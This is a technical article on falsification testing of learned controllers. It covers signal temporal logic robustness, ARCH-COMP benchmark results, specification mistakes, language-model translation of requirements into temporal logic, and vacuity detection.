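# Specification adequacy and vacuous satisfaction in the falsification of learned controllers

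## What a falsification campaign checks, and what a clean result leaves open

Falsification tests a software-controlled physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a pacemaker, by searching simulations of it for a failure. An engineer writes the system's requirements as a formula in a formal logic. A search program then tries one input after another, looking for a simulation that violates the formula. If it finds one, the engineer has a concrete failure to study. If it finds none before the budget runs out, the campaign is clean, and someone has to judge how much that result shows about the system.

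How much a clean result shows depends partly on how well the program searched and partly on the formula, since the search can only find violations of that formula. *Specification adequacy* is the degree to which satisfying the formulas amounts to behaving as intended. *Vacuous satisfaction* occurs when a formula holds but some part of it made no difference to the result, most often because the situation that part describes never came up.

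Specification adequacy and vacuous satisfaction matter more for a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from equations an engineer wrote. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, say a key drawback of neural networks is that people cannot understand how they operate. Without a readable control law, the case for such a controller depends more on tests, and therefore on the formulas the tests check.

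### The closed loop and its traces

The simulated system has a physical part, the plant, and a controller that steers it. The controller reads measurements of the plant and computes a command, the plant responds, and the controller reads the new measurements, which makes a closed loop. An environment supplies whatever comes from outside the loop, such as turbulence, a driver's foot on the pedal, or a diabetic patient's meal.

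A simulation takes an initial state and an input signal and produces a trace, which records every signal over the run. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan treat the plant and controller as deterministic, as industrial models usually are. The same initial state and input therefore always give the same trace, and all the uncertainty is in the choice of initial state and input.

### Signal temporal logic

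Requirements for such systems are mostly about quantities and deadlines: the speed stays under a limit, the pressure returns to its range within so many seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements of this kind. Its smallest pieces are predicates, comparisons such as speed ≤ 120 that are true or false at each moment of a trace. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them in the ordinary way, and two operators add time:

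- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at every moment from a to b time units from now.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at one moment at least in that window.

The full logic also has an "until" operator, from which G and F can be defined. Each time window is measured from the moment its operator is evaluated, so a nested operator's window moves with that moment. For example, G[0,30] F[0,2] φ requires that, from every moment in the first thirty seconds, φ hold at some point within the next two seconds.

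Many requirements are conditional. For example, if a request arrives, an acknowledgement must follow, or if the engine speed stays low, the car must not go fast. STL writes these as an implication, trigger → response. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) rewrites every implication as "not the trigger, or the response", which is its standard logical meaning. The implication is therefore true whenever the trigger is false, whether or not the response holds.

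### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict gives a search program little guidance. A car that nearly exceeded the speed limit and a car that stayed parked both pass. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such a measure for metric temporal logic, an older relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did the same for STL.

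The definition is recursive. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t.

- For a predicate, ρ is the margin by which the comparison holds. For speed ≤ 120 it is 120 − speed(t).
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) is the larger of the two.
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the largest value over the same window.

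An implication means "either the trigger is false or the response is true", so its robustness at time t is the larger of −ρ(trigger, t) and ρ(response, t). The robustness of a whole trace is the specification's robustness at time 0.

Suppose a simulator records a car's speed v once a second. The formula G[0,3](v > 50 → F[0,2](v < 40)) means that whenever the speed exceeds 50 in the first three seconds, it drops below 40 within two seconds.

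| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 30 | 55 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Trigger, v − 50 | −20 | 5 | 10 | −12 | | |
| v < 40, as 40 − v | 10 | −15 | −20 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Response, largest 40 − v over two seconds | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Implication | 20 | 2 | 4 | 12 | | |

At time 1 the car is 5 over the trigger speed, so "not the trigger" has robustness −5. The response window covers times 1, 2 and 3, with margins of −15, −20 and 2, the largest of which is 2. The implication takes the larger of −5 and 2, which is also 2. "Always" then takes the smallest entry in the bottom row, so the trace satisfies the formula with robustness 2. If the car had been going 43 at time 3, the robustness would have been −3, a violation.

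### The search

With a number to push downwards, the hunt for a failure becomes a minimisation problem, and a falsification campaign is a loop:

1. The program picks an initial state and an input signal. A continuous signal has infinitely many values, so the program fixes only a few of them, at evenly spaced control points, and fills in the rest by interpolation.
2. The simulator runs the closed loop and returns a trace.
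3. A monitor computes the robustness of the formula on that trace.
4. If the number is negative, the search stops with a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser looks at the scores so far and proposes another input, until the budget of simulations is gone.

Robustness is computed from nested minima and maxima, so it is generally neither smooth nor convex. Most tools use optimisers that need only robustness scores, not gradients.

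Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car that starts from rest. The formula is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), and a candidate input is ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 inside the window and a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle all the way gives a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, which is a counterexample. The first input also takes the car over 120, but only shortly after second 20, when the formula no longer applies.

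Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe a search that finds no counterexample as inconclusive. Examples in the records of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition among tools for testing and verifying such systems, show that this caveat matters in practice.

### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

The falsification part of the competition maintains a shared set of models and formulas, which Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list in full. Much of the research on falsification uses it. In outline:

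| Model | What it simulates | One of its formulas, in words |
|---|---|---|
| AT | Car with automatic transmission | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds |
| AFC | Air-fuel control in an engine | After a sharp throttle change, the ratio error is small from 1 to 5 seconds later |
| NN | Magnet that a neural network levitates | See below |
| CC | Five cars in a chase | The last gap stays at or below 40 |
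| F16 | Ground collision avoidance | Altitude stays above zero |
| SC | Steam condenser with a recurrent neural network as controller | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35 |
| PM | Pacemaker | At least 8 and at most 15 paces in 10 seconds |
| SB1–SB5 | Synthetic models, trained on traces that satisfy a chosen formula | A single output stays below 20 |

Each tool gets ten runs per formula and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The looser of two sets of input rules lets participants choose how to describe their input signals, and the stricter one requires piecewise constant signals with a fixed number of segments. The organisers also replay the submitted inputs to confirm the violations where their checker supports the model.

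Under the looser rules, uniform random sampling found no violation of the 120 speed limit in ten runs, although pressing the pedal to the floor is enough to cause one. The steam condenser is a more worrying case. No tool that reported on it in 2026 found a violation. Part-X, a method that estimates what share of the inputs violates a formula, put the upper bound on that share at zero with 95 per cent confidence under the looser rules. Yet in the 2025 competition FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, had found a violation of the same formula in all ten runs, after 45.1 simulations on average by the figures that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce. Part-X's bound applies only to the family of input signals it sampled, and FReaK may have used a different one, so the two results may be compatible. Still, a reader who saw only the 2026 results would have thought the controller sound.

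### The levitating magnet

The NN benchmark derives from an example in MathWorks' *Design NARMA-L2 Neural Controller in Simulink*. A magnet floats above an electromagnet and can move only up and down. The controller sets the current in the coil to bring the magnet to a reference height. An engineer first trains a neural network to predict the magnet's future position, using an equation that keeps the control input outside its nonlinear part, so the engineer can then solve for the input that would put the magnet at the reference height. This solution is the controller, which needs no separate training.

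The input to the benchmark is the reference, Ref, which may lie anywhere from 1 to 3 and may jump. The output is the magnet's position, Pos. Khandait and colleagues give the purpose in words: after a change in the reference, the position "eventually stabilizes around that value with a small error." The formula is

`G[1,37]( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03|Ref|  →  F[0,2] G[0,1] ¬(0.005 + 0.03|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref|) )`

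The error is |Pos − Ref|, and the threshold, 0.005 + 0.03|Ref|, grows with the magnitude of the reference. At Ref = 2 the threshold is 0.005 + 0.06 = 0.065. The negated comparison at the end means that the error is below the threshold. The whole formula means that whenever the error exceeds the threshold between second 1 and second 37, it must drop below the threshold within two seconds and stay there for one full second. The last check starts at second 37 and can need three more seconds, so it can run until second 40, when the simulation ends.

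Suppose the magnet has settled at 2 and the reference jumps to 2.5 at second 10. The magnet cannot jump with it, so the error is suddenly about 0.5, against a threshold of 0.08 at the new reference. The trigger holds, and by second 12 the magnet must have begun a full second inside the band. This is the behaviour that the requirement is about. (A jump from 2 to 2.05 would not do it, because an error of 0.05 is still under the threshold of 0.0665.)

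Now suppose the reference stays at 2 for the whole run and the magnet settles before second 1 with an error of 0.01. The error never exceeds 0.065 in the window, so the trigger never holds and the implication is true at every moment. The robustness is 0.065 − 0.01 = 0.055, so the run passes, but the trace contains no information about how the controller handles a step.

The controller does violate this formula. Random sampling under the looser rules found a violation in all ten runs, after 38.6 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who had a large language model propose the inputs and stopped each run at 100 simulations, found a violation in only one of ten runs, so the other nine were clean even though the controller can violate the formula.

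The competition also has a variant with 0.04 in place of 0.03, which raises the threshold at Ref = 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. Under the looser rules, random sampling found no violations in ten runs on this variant, though it had found them in all ten with 0.03 and the same magnet and network. A tool named ForeSee still found violations in nine runs on the variant. Which coefficient is right depends on what the magnet is for, and simulation can't determine that.

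### How a pass can mislead

Even a perfect search, one that would find a violation if any existed, leaves the formula itself unexamined.

A campaign may find no violation because it never tested the formula. One that only held the reference constant would pass the magnet every time. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the textbook example, a requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, which holds trivially in a system where no request occurs. A learned controller can itself cause the problem. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes clauses that look satisfied only because the trained policy never enters the situation where they apply.

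The formula may also mean something other than its author intended. The magnet formula is meant to require the position to stabilise, but a magnet that repeatedly left the band would still satisfy it, provided it returned within the deadline each time and stayed for a second. Dokhanchi and colleagues warn that passing an incorrect requirement gives "a false sense of system correctness." Running more simulations does not help, because each one checks the same incorrect formula.

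The formula may also be correct but omit a requirement that matters. The magnet formula mentions only position and reference, so it doesn't limit the current in the coil. It also doesn't limit how far the magnet may overshoot in the two seconds after a step, so a controller that sent the magnet well past the target would pass if it brought it back in time.

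## How formulas come to say something other than what was meant

Most formulas start out as a sentence, and the meaning can change when someone turns the sentence into logic. Dokhanchi and colleagues saw this happen in an online survey of people who already knew temporal logic. One sentence in the survey described a car whose speed v, at some time in the first 30 seconds, goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic translated it as

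`F[0,30]( v > 100  →  G[0,20](v > 100) )`

Every possible trace satisfies the formula, including the trace of a parked car, even though the formula looks right and has the 30 seconds, the 20 seconds and the 100 in the expected places.

### A formula that no trace can violate

"Eventually" needs only one moment in the first 30 seconds at which the implication holds. Every trace has such a moment:

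1. Suppose the speed is 100 or less at some moment t between second 0 and second 30. The trigger, v > 100, is false at t, so the implication is true at t, and the trace satisfies the formula.
2. Suppose there is no such moment. Then the speed is above 100 all the way from second 0 to second 30. At second 0, the response asks for a speed above 100 until second 20, and the car delivers that. The implication is true at second 0, and again the trace satisfies the formula.

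One of the two cases must apply, so no trace can violate the formula. Such a formula is a tautology, which software can detect before any simulation.

The second case works only because 20 seconds fit inside 30. If the sentence had asked for 40 seconds above 100, a car that held 110 until second 35 and then slowed to 90 would violate the corresponding formula. That formula would still be nearly useless, since any car at or below 100 for even one moment in the first 30 seconds would satisfy it.

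Replacing the implication arrow with "and" fixes the formula, which then simplifies to F[0,30] G[0,20](v > 100). An implication belongs under "always", where it is automatically true at moments the requirement isn't about and the other moments are still checked. Under "eventually", one moment where it is automatically true is enough to satisfy the whole formula.

A parked car has v = 0 throughout, so its trace clearly violates the repaired formula, with robustness −100. On the same trace, the tautology has robustness +100. No input can make the tautology's robustness negative, so a falsification campaign would use its whole budget without finding a violation.

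The same formula appeared in a separate study, in which thirty people used a graphical tool, VISPEC, to write formulas for ten sentences about a car. Twenty came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten came from industry and had some. Dokhanchi and colleagues list several of their mistakes. For the sentence above, one participant wrote F[0,30](v > 100) and F[0,20](v > 100), which a car satisfies by reaching 101 for an instant at second 5. Another sentence required that, at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. The participant's formula required the speed to be above 100 for the entire 40 seconds. A third sentence described a chain of events, each conditional on the one before, and the participant turned it into three separate events that could happen in any order.

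### The same arrow in a transmission requirement

Dokhanchi and colleagues made a similar mistake themselves. Their paper tests a car's automatic transmission against four requirements, and the fourth says in words that the speed v exceeds 80 within 10 seconds and that, from that point on, the engine speed ω stays below 4,500. The formula beside it is

`F[0,10]( v ≥ 80  →  G[0,30](ω ≤ 4500) )`

The verbal description uses "and" where the formula has an implication arrow. If the car starts below 80, the trigger is false at second 0, which is enough to satisfy the formula. If the car starts from rest, the robustness is at least 80 in every run, whatever the engine does afterwards.

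A car that started at 90, stayed above 80 for ten seconds and then over-revved at second 15 would violate this formula, so it isn't a tautology. But a campaign in which every run starts from rest can't find a violation. By the paper's count, 1,996 of 2,000 simulated runs didn't reach 80 in the first ten seconds, so each breaks the requirement as worded but satisfies the formula.

The paper's analysis later treats v ≥ 80 as a trigger, so the arrow is not a misprint. The arrow may be older than the paper, which credits its requirements to a 2014 set of automotive benchmarks by Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos.

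Choosing the right formula is harder than spotting the wrong one, because the sentence alone doesn't settle what was meant. Replacing the arrow with "and" matches the words, but then a driver who never touches the pedal violates the requirement, even though the transmission isn't at fault. Perhaps the intention was that whenever the car reaches 80 in the first ten seconds, the engine speed stays low from then on. In that case the arrow is correct and "eventually" should be "always".

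If a formula is too strict, falsification returns a counterexample, and an engineer who examines it may see that the behaviour is fine and the formula is wrong. If a formula is too weak, the search returns nothing, so nobody has a reason to check the formula. The mistakes that survive a falsification campaign therefore tend to be those that make the formula easier to satisfy.

### How well people read temporal logic

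A second person reading the formula might catch such a mistake. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. This needed testing because none of the 25 papers they found claiming that temporal-logic formulas were interpretable had tested the claim on anyone besides the papers' own authors.

The study's 62 participants judged formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose. This task is close to judging specification adequacy, with winning the game as the intended behaviour.

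On average, participants answered 45 per cent of their 30 cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. However, half of the cases in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect 50 per cent, more than the average participant scored.

Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when the formula was valid and when it permitted a loss. The tendency was strong in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. A bias towards "valid" makes reviewers more likely to miss weak formulas.

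Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 most familiar participants were very confident regardless of whether they were right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to help people judge formulas by making them work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas for a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. A control group simply answered "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups first had to draw paths on the grid that satisfied the formula. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the formula.

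Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62 per cent, the group that drew paths without feedback 66, and the group that drew them with feedback 67. These differences weren't significant. The drawing groups took about twice as long. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent, so the result isn't clearly better than the 45 per cent in the earlier study. The bias towards "valid" didn't reappear as a significant effect.

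Part of the trouble was that people misread the formulas. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths people drew broke the formula they were meant to satisfy. But drawing correct paths didn't always help, because three winning paths don't rule out a fourth that loses. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. One participant used a better method, falsification by hand, by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for a way to let it.

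### Two recurring misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues studied more experienced people: students in applied logic courses and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is an older logic in which propositions are true or false at each step, with no real-valued signals or deadlines in seconds. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants did well at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. They misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and they left out "always" or "eventually" or added them by accident.

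The textbook request-and-acknowledgement requirement is G(request → F ack), where G means "always". If the writer omits the G, the remaining formula, request → F ack, applies only to step 0. A trace in which the first request arrives at step 5 and the system never answers it still satisfies this formula.

The everyday word "until" and the operator U differ in two ways. Take the requirement that an alarm sounds until the operator acknowledges it, written as alarm U ack. The formula is true only if an acknowledgement happens at some step and the alarm is on at every step before that. An alarm that sounds for ever in an empty control room violates the formula because nobody acknowledges it, although most people would say that the alarm had done its job. The formula also allows the alarm to keep ringing after the acknowledgement, so a requirement that it stop has to be written as a separate clause.

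These tasks all differ somewhat from writing requirements for a controller. The two game studies tested reading, mostly on people new to formal methods, in a single session with an unfamiliar system. An engineer who knows the plant and can run simulations should do better. But the experimenters always supplied the intent, as a sentence or as the rules of a game, while an engineer also has to decide what to require, such as whether the coefficient in the magnet formula should be 0.03 or 0.04. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to engineering practice. Engineers probably do make the same kinds of mistake, given that specialists published the transmission formula.

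### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula instead. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called STL-BENCH, which has 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, each with a reference formula in STL. The requirements cover subjects from parking to satellite control, and about 73 per cent of them need a calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres.

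They also trained a small model, ReasonSTL, which hands durations, unit conversions and arithmetic to ordinary software. An automatic check compared each output with the reference formula piece by piece, while people judged a sample of 100 outputs per language by meaning. The two methods gave very different results.

| Model | Exact match, English | Exact match, Chinese | Judged by people, English | Judged by people, Chinese |
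|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 47% | 53% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 27% | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 27% | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 19% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 19% | – | – |

The automatic check clearly scores the general-purpose models too low. Claude Opus 4.7's English score doubles when people mark the formulas instead. Even so, about half of the formulas were wrong for each of the three models that people marked. The same three models scored between 51 and 54 per cent on roughly 200 further requirements that people had written without templates.

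Ye and colleagues sorted 75 wrong outputs from GPT-5.4 by type of error, allowing more than one type per output. The rates may be out of date because newer models exist, but the types are worth knowing.

The most common error, in 40.0 per cent of the outputs, was an invented temporal operator. One requirement began "If the current surges past 75 amperes", and the reference formula has the trigger current > 75. GPT-5.4 wrote rise(current > 75), which is true only at the moment the current crosses the threshold. A current that starts at 80 and stays there never sets off this trigger, so the formula is weaker than the reference. It is less clear that the formula is wrong, because "surges past" could well describe a crossing. The benchmark counts it as an error under a convention that an operator like "rise" needs an explicit transition in the text.

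Numerical and unit errors affected 34.7 per cent of the outputs, and ambiguous signal names affected another 34.7 per cent. Many of the naming errors may be harmless. For example, the automatic check rejects a formula that uses rotational_speed where the reference has rpm, which an engineer would fix in seconds.

Some of the reference formulas were themselves faulty, and Ye and colleagues left those cases out of the 75. In one, a robot arm had to stay within 5 centimetres of a target point, but the reference formula used a square instead of a circle and allowed only 5 millimetres in each direction.

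The trained model made a mistake much like the missing "always". An antenna's pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre, and if it exceeded 0.8 it had to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The reference formula and ReasonSTL's output differ only in where a bracket closes:

- Reference: `G[0,120]( pitch < 1.2  and  (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)) )`
- ReasonSTL: `G[0,120]( pitch < 1.2 )  and  (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5))`

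In the second formula, the recovery rule applies only at second 0. Suppose the pitch starts at 0.2, climbs to 1.0 by second 30 and stays there. The antenna never recovers, so the reference formula has robustness −0.2. But ReasonSTL's formula has robustness +0.2 on the same trace, so a campaign would count the run as a pass.

### A more favourable result

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave six models 15 requirements from real specification documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers marked the resulting 450 LTL formulas by hand. The first attempt was right about three quarters of the time on average, from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. They judge this good enough to be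 useful in practice for drafting.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from the numbers alone. LTL has no thresholds or units to get wrong, the models could choose their own names for propositions, and the markers accepted any equivalent formula. Fifteen requirements are also a small sample, and the results varied widely between requirements.

The worst result was for a short requirement that permits manual override except during two conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only 17 per cent of the translations were right. GPT-5 mini wrote, in effect, that whenever automatic mode is selected and neither condition is active, override is permitted at the next step. When either condition is active, the trigger is false, so a system that permits override then still satisfies the formula, although the point of the requirement was to forbid it.

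Newcomb and Ochoa found that 23 of the 450 formulas had logic that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Another 32 left out part of the requirement. A falsification campaign is least likely to expose these two kinds of mistake. They affect a minority of the formulas, but a reviewer can also easily approve a short formula that is missing one condition.

Sometimes a requirement has no single correct translation. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. They built a translation tool around small open models and tested it on 36 difficult requirements, after removing stored examples that overlapped with the test. The tool matched the expert's reading in 50.0 per cent of cases and any plausible reading in 63.9 per cent.

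One of those requirements was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The expert took this to mean whenever a and b are not both true. Without a similar stored example, the tool translated it as whenever both are false. A trace in which a is true, b is false and c never holds violates the expert's formula but satisfies the tool's. Adding or changing the stored example changed the tool's translation, so whoever fills the example library also decides how the tool interprets ambiguous requirements.

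Small changes in wording could also change the translation. One version of the tool correctly translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as G(message → F delivered), but it translated "No message is left undelivered" as G(delivered), which requires a delivery at every step.

### A translator that can abstain

The tools above return a formula for every requirement, even when the formula is doubtful. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that can withhold the formula. Its method, selective conformal prediction, works with any translator because it uses only the requirement and the formulas the translator produces.

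Each formula gets a suspicion score between 0 and 1, the average of two parts. For the first, a language model translates the formula back into English and another model rates how well the result agrees with the original requirement. For the second, the translator translates the requirement five times, and the score rises with the share of results that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. The two parts catch different mistakes. Repetition alone misses many mistakes, since 37.5 per cent of the consistent translations on STL were still wrong.

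The cut-off for the score comes from a calibration set of n requirements with known reference formulas. For any possible cut-off, let L be the number of wrong formulas that the system would release from this set. The method picks the highest cut-off for which

`(L + 1) / (n + 1)  ≤  α`

where α is the risk that the user will accept. The extra 1 allows for the new requirement, whose result nobody knows yet. With 200 calibration requirements and α = 0.10, the cut-off may let through 19 wrong formulas, since 20/201 is just under 0.10. If no cut-off meets the condition, the system withholds everything.

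The probability that a new requirement produces a formula that is both wrong and released is guaranteed to be at most α. This probability is averaged over possible calibration sets, and the guarantee holds only if new requirements resemble those used for calibration.

Wang and colleagues tested a system that uses GPT-5.2 to translate requirements into formulas. GPT-5.2 got 48 per cent of its translations wrong on their benchmark. At α = 0.10, the system released formulas for 34.7 per cent of the STL requirements and none of the LTL requirements.

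α, here 10 per cent, is a share of all requirements, including those for which the system withheld its answer, so the share of released formulas that are wrong can be higher. If the system releases wrong formulas for 10 requirements in 100, and releases about 35 formulas in total, 29 per cent of the released formulas are wrong. That is a real improvement on 48 per cent, but an engineer would still have to check every released formula.

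The condition about resemblance also matters. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on their hardest STL requirements and tested on the middle group, the share of released, wrong formulas rose to 15.1 per cent. A filter meant to catch unfamiliar requirements didn't reduce it. A company that calibrated on a public benchmark and then fed in its own requirements could have the same problem.

"Wrong" here also means different from the reference formula, so the guarantee depends on the references being right. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. No score based on the text alone can be used to determine which formula was intended, so it makes sense for a translator to ask the person who wrote the requirement.

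## When a satisfied formula counts as vacuous

A formula can express its author's intent exactly and still pass without testing anything. For example, the request-and-acknowledgement formula, G(request → F ack), passes when no request occurs.

Hardware engineers met this problem in model checking, where a program either proves that every possible behaviour of a circuit satisfies a formula or returns a behaviour that violates it. Kupferman and Vardi observed in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that when the proof succeeded, most tools gave no evidence of how the circuit satisfied the formula. In 1994 Beatty and Bryant, who were verifying a microprocessor, called the case where the trigger never occurs "antecedent failure", after the logical term for the "if" part of a conditional.

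### From a missing trigger to any idle part

Beer and colleagues gave the first general definition. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula has a subformula (a part that is itself a formula) that one could replace with any other formula, and the system would still satisfy the whole. If a circuit never receives a request, for example, one could replace "ack" with "the valve is open", or with something impossible, and the formula would still hold. The definition doesn't mention triggers, so it also covers formulas with no "if" in them.

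The same group reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal-verification runs of a new hardware design. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman quote this figure and the group's remark that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure summarises one laboratory's experience with circuits and covers only the first runs, when mistakes are presumably most common.

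The figure also comes from model checking, which considers every behaviour, so a missing trigger there means that the trigger cannot occur in the model. In a falsification campaign, the trigger may be possible but the search may not have produced it. Any formula that is vacuous in the model is also vacuous on every set of runs of that model, so a simulation campaign on the same designs would have had at least as many vacuous passes, though how many more is unknown.

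### Polarity

There are infinitely many possible replacements, so nobody can try them all. Kupferman and Vardi showed that it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy.

The hardest replacement for a subformula depends on its polarity. An occurrence is positive if it is under an even number of negations, including zero, and negative if it is under an odd number. Without the arrow, the request formula is G(¬request ∨ F ack), where ∨ means "or", so "ack" is positive and "request" is negative.

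Making a positive part true at more moments can only help the formula, and making it false at more moments can only hurt. The worst replacement is therefore "false" at every moment. If the system still satisfies the formula with "false" in that place, it would satisfy it with anything there. For a negative part, the worst replacement is "true". The request formula has two such tests:

- Replacing "ack" with "false" leaves G(¬request), meaning that no request ever occurs.
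- Replacing "request" with "true" leaves G F ack, meaning that from every moment an acknowledgement still follows, whether or not anyone asked.

A system that satisfies either of these formulas satisfies the original vacuously. Each test only checks a slightly different formula, so an existing model checker or trace monitor can run it.

The shortcut works for a single occurrence, or for several occurrences that all have the same polarity, as *Regular Vacuity* (2005) explains. It can fail when the same subformula appears with both polarities. For example, G(lamp → next lamp) means "whenever the lamp is on, it is on at the next step". Here "lamp" has negative polarity on the left of the arrow and positive polarity on the right. Replacing both occurrences with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that always holds. But replacing both with a signal that is on at one step and off at the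 next would make the formula false, so whether the formula holds does depend on "lamp".

The same formula exposes a weakness in the original definition, which allows only replacements built from signals already in the model. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) points out that adding irrelevant signals to the model can then change the verdict. Suppose the lamp is always on and the model has no other signal. Every available replacement is constant over time, so the formula stays true under all of them and counts as vacuous. Suppose we then add an unrelated clock that alternates between on and off. Replacing the lamp with the clock makes the formula false, so it no longer counts as vacuous, although the lamp behaves as before.

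Armoni and colleagues proposed a repair in 2003. They replace part of the formula with a new signal that may take any sequence of values, even one that nothing in the model produces. Under this definition, the lamp matters with or without the clock. Gurfinkel and Chechik found a further problem for logics that describe several possible futures at once, but for linear logics such as LTL, their definition agrees with Armoni's.

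### In a model, a test suite, a formula or a trace

So far the system has been a complete model. Suppose a designer forgot to connect the request line of a circuit. Then no behaviour of the circuit contains a request, so the request formula is vacuous in the model. The fault is in the circuit, or perhaps in the designer's idea of what it should do.

Now suppose the line works but every test leaves it switched off. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity, because the tests also satisfy a stronger formula, here G(¬request), that the circuit as a whole violates. They call vacuity in the model itself strong vacuity. An engineer who sees only the tests, as in a falsification campaign, cannot tell weak vacuity from strong. More tests may produce the trigger, or it may be that no input can. With a learned controller, the trained policy itself may keep the trigger from occurring.

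Ball and Kupferman present their check as a complement to measuring how much of the system the tests exercised. Tests can exercise every part of a system without exercising every part of its specification, since different people may have designed the two. Checking one occurrence at a time takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the tests.

Some formulas are vacuous whatever the system. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the example

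`G(busy → F grant)  and  G(¬busy → F grant)`

A grant must follow whether or not the resource is busy, so the formula simplifies to G F grant. This redundancy is called inherent vacuity. The tautology about the car in the previous section is an extreme case, because it simplifies to "true". Software can detect inherent vacuity before any simulation.

There are two natural ways to define inherent vacuity. One requires a single part of the formula to be idle in every system that satisfies the formula. The other requires only that every such system satisfy the formula vacuously, perhaps because of a different part each time. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent. If no single part is idle everywhere, then each part matters in some system that satisfies the formula. These systems can be combined into one large system that may start in any of them. The combined system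 satisfies the formula, and every part matters in it, so it does not satisfy the formula vacuously.

That argument applies only to a system with more than one behaviour, and a simulation trace is a single behaviour. Consider the formula "the pump is on or the valve is open", checked once at the start. If a trace starts with the pump on and the valve closed, the formula still passes after we delete the valve condition. If the valve is open and the pump is off, we can delete the pump condition instead. If both conditions hold, we can delete either one. Every trace that satisfies this formula therefore satisfies it vacuously, although the formula has no superfluous part and nothing is wrong with the traces. A suite that contains the first two traces is not vacuous, because deleting either condition makes the formula fail on one of them.

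Fisman and colleagues set aside the case of a system with a single behaviour because it did not interest them. This case matters more in falsification, where a monitor judges one trace at a time. Dokhanchi and colleagues adapted the definition to single traces, so that a trace satisfies a formula vacuously if one can replace some part of the formula with anything and the trace still satisfies the result.

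### Deleting literals on a single trace

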